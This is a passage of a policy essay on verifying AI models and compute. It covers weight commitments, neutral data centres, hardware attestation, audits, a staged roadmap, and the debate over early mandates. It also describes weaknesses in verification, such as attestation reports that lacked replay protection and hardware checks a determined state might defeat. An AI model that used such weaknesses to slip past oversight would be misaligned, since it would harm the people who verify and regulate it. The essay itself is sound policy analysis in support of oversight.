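1. Equipment in the inspected country's data centre produces commitments to everything that went into a computation, including the code and the weights.
2. The country later supplies the actual data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together. The commitments show that it is the same data.
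3. The neutral data centre runs the other side's secret tests and releases only the results.

The commitments could come from the protected areas in existing AI chips or from new devices on the data centre's network. Harack and colleagues published the scheme in July 2025, three months before Intel responded to the physical attacks on its chips. Those attacks don't defeat the scheme outright, because both sides would inspect the machines and then monitor them continuously.

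Baker and colleagues instead divide the task into four checks. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared models came from the declared computation, confirm that those models have the required properties, such as a certain test result, account for all the computing in known data centres, and look for hidden data centres. The first two checks resemble what a hospital would want from its supplier, but the last two go well beyond that. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

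How long verification would take to set up depends on the method. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation. Harack and colleagues think countries could design, build and install separate monitoring devices after perhaps several months of focused work, though they say many questions about the cost and difficulty of the network devices remain open. New security features inside AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the hardware already in use. Regulating data centres as a whole is estimated to take a few years of intense effort.

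Baker and colleagues doubt that today's hardware-based checks would stop a determined state, and they give no overall date. They would develop and pilot each method, have world-class experts attack it, and only then manufacture it in quantity. It seems hard to fit those steps into the several months given in the more optimistic study, unless the experts find very few flaws.

Political interest has grown since both studies appeared. China's foreign ministry said Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, The Standard reported. In July, staff at leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They said the world currently lacks such tools, according to Fortune (2026).

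The dialogue may not create much demand for verification, though. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes about access and verification could disrupt the talks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the talks to avoid negotiating an arms-control-style deal and remain a modest exchange of technical practices, which doesn't need inspectors.

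Governments may therefore wait for an agreement before paying for verification, and decline to negotiate one because they can't verify it. The Cold War offers some encouragement. Harack and colleagues explain that new ways to verify missiles, developed before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, widened the range of realistic deals and eventually helped make that treaty possible.

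### The case against early mandates

Opponents of early mandates argue that a law could force everyone to use a method that later turns out to be weak. Meta's service shows how easily this could happen. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) found that the servers' attestation reports originally lacked the usual protection against reuse, because they contained neither a timestamp nor a random number from the phone. The reviewers also looked at how phones could recognise outdated chip firmware with publicly known flaws, since compromised firmware could report a false version. Meta now has the phone check the version against a certificate signed by AMD.

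A company with many security engineers made these mistakes in a well-funded project. A law written a year earlier around that report format could have made every developer copy the flaw. The tests behind a safety claim are also unsettled. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls assessing AI systems "an open technical and policy challenge." Brundage and colleagues support audits but warn that standards shouldn't lock in immature practices and that mandates could burden innovators without improving safety enough to justify it.

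The cost could also favour large companies. A level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is 6% to 12% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $5 million, but at most 0.12% for one that earns $500 million. The smaller company could not come close to affording to build something like Private Cloud Compute. Baker and colleagues add that verification without proper limits could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

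A law can reduce these problems by specifying a result and leaving the method open. For example, it could require that customers be able to detect when the model they're using isn't the one that was tested. Developers could then replace a broken method without waiting for new legislation. But a rule this general would let developers choose the weakest method a regulator would accept, so someone would have to keep testing the methods.

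The argument about size is a strong objection to requiring special hardware or a proof of every answer, but a weak one to requiring a hash or a signature, which cost almost nothing. Revenue thresholds like those in California and Illinois would exempt the smallest developers, and shared open-source tools, which Harack and colleagues recommend, would help those just above the line. Verification could even help a small company compete. A hospital may trust Google because of its reputation, while an unknown developer could offer proof instead.

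Waiting also has a drawback. If chips with better protection take several years to spread, each year's delay in ordering them leaves more data centres full of machines that outsiders can't trust.

### From disclosure to built-in proof

Governments and developers could introduce the cheap requirements first and make the others depend on evidence that the methods work. One possible order is:

| Stage | What outsiders get | What it needs |
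|---|---|---|
| 1. Named versions | A commitment to the tested system in the safety report, and the same signed value with each answer | A law or a contract; no new technology |
| 2. Confirmed match | An auditor's finding that the system in use is the tested one | More auditors and agreed criteria |
| 3. Attested services | Hardware evidence that a customer's software checks before sending a question | Enclaves that work across many GPUs, independent logs, and trials by hostile experts |
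| 4. Proof against the owner | Proofs of randomly chosen answers, and machines that resist tampering by their owners | Cheaper proofs, new hardware and research funding |

Large developers could begin the first stage immediately. The second stage could build on Illinois's yearly audits, which start in 2028, if the state told auditors to compare the two versions. Hospitals and defence ministries could require the third stage before anyone else does, because they have the most to lose and can write it into their contracts. The fourth stage would suit the most capable models and agreements between rival states.

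A method would become compulsory only after a pilot and a serious attempt to break it, the same sequence Baker and colleagues suggest for states. But developers run the pilots and could delay them indefinitely. A law could set a date by which they must either complete a pilot or explain publicly why they haven't.

Some evidence on whether developers need to be forced could arrive fairly soon, because the first stage is so cheap that a developer willing to verify its safety claims has little reason to delay it. If several of the largest developers adopt it by the end of 2027 where no law or contract requires it, the case for a mandate will look weaker. If none does, and developers add signed evidence only for government customers who insist on it, relying on voluntary adoption will be hard to defend.

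Critics of mandates also make testable predictions. If a state requires a particular method, researchers break it, and developers must keep using it for years until the law changes, the critics will have been right that mandates lock in bad technology. They will have been right that mandates put small developers at a disadvantage if those developers leave the state's market, or start renting a verified service from a large developer because they can't afford their own. Illinois will provide an early comparison of costs, because developers just above its $500 million threshold will have to pay for audits that those just below it can skip.
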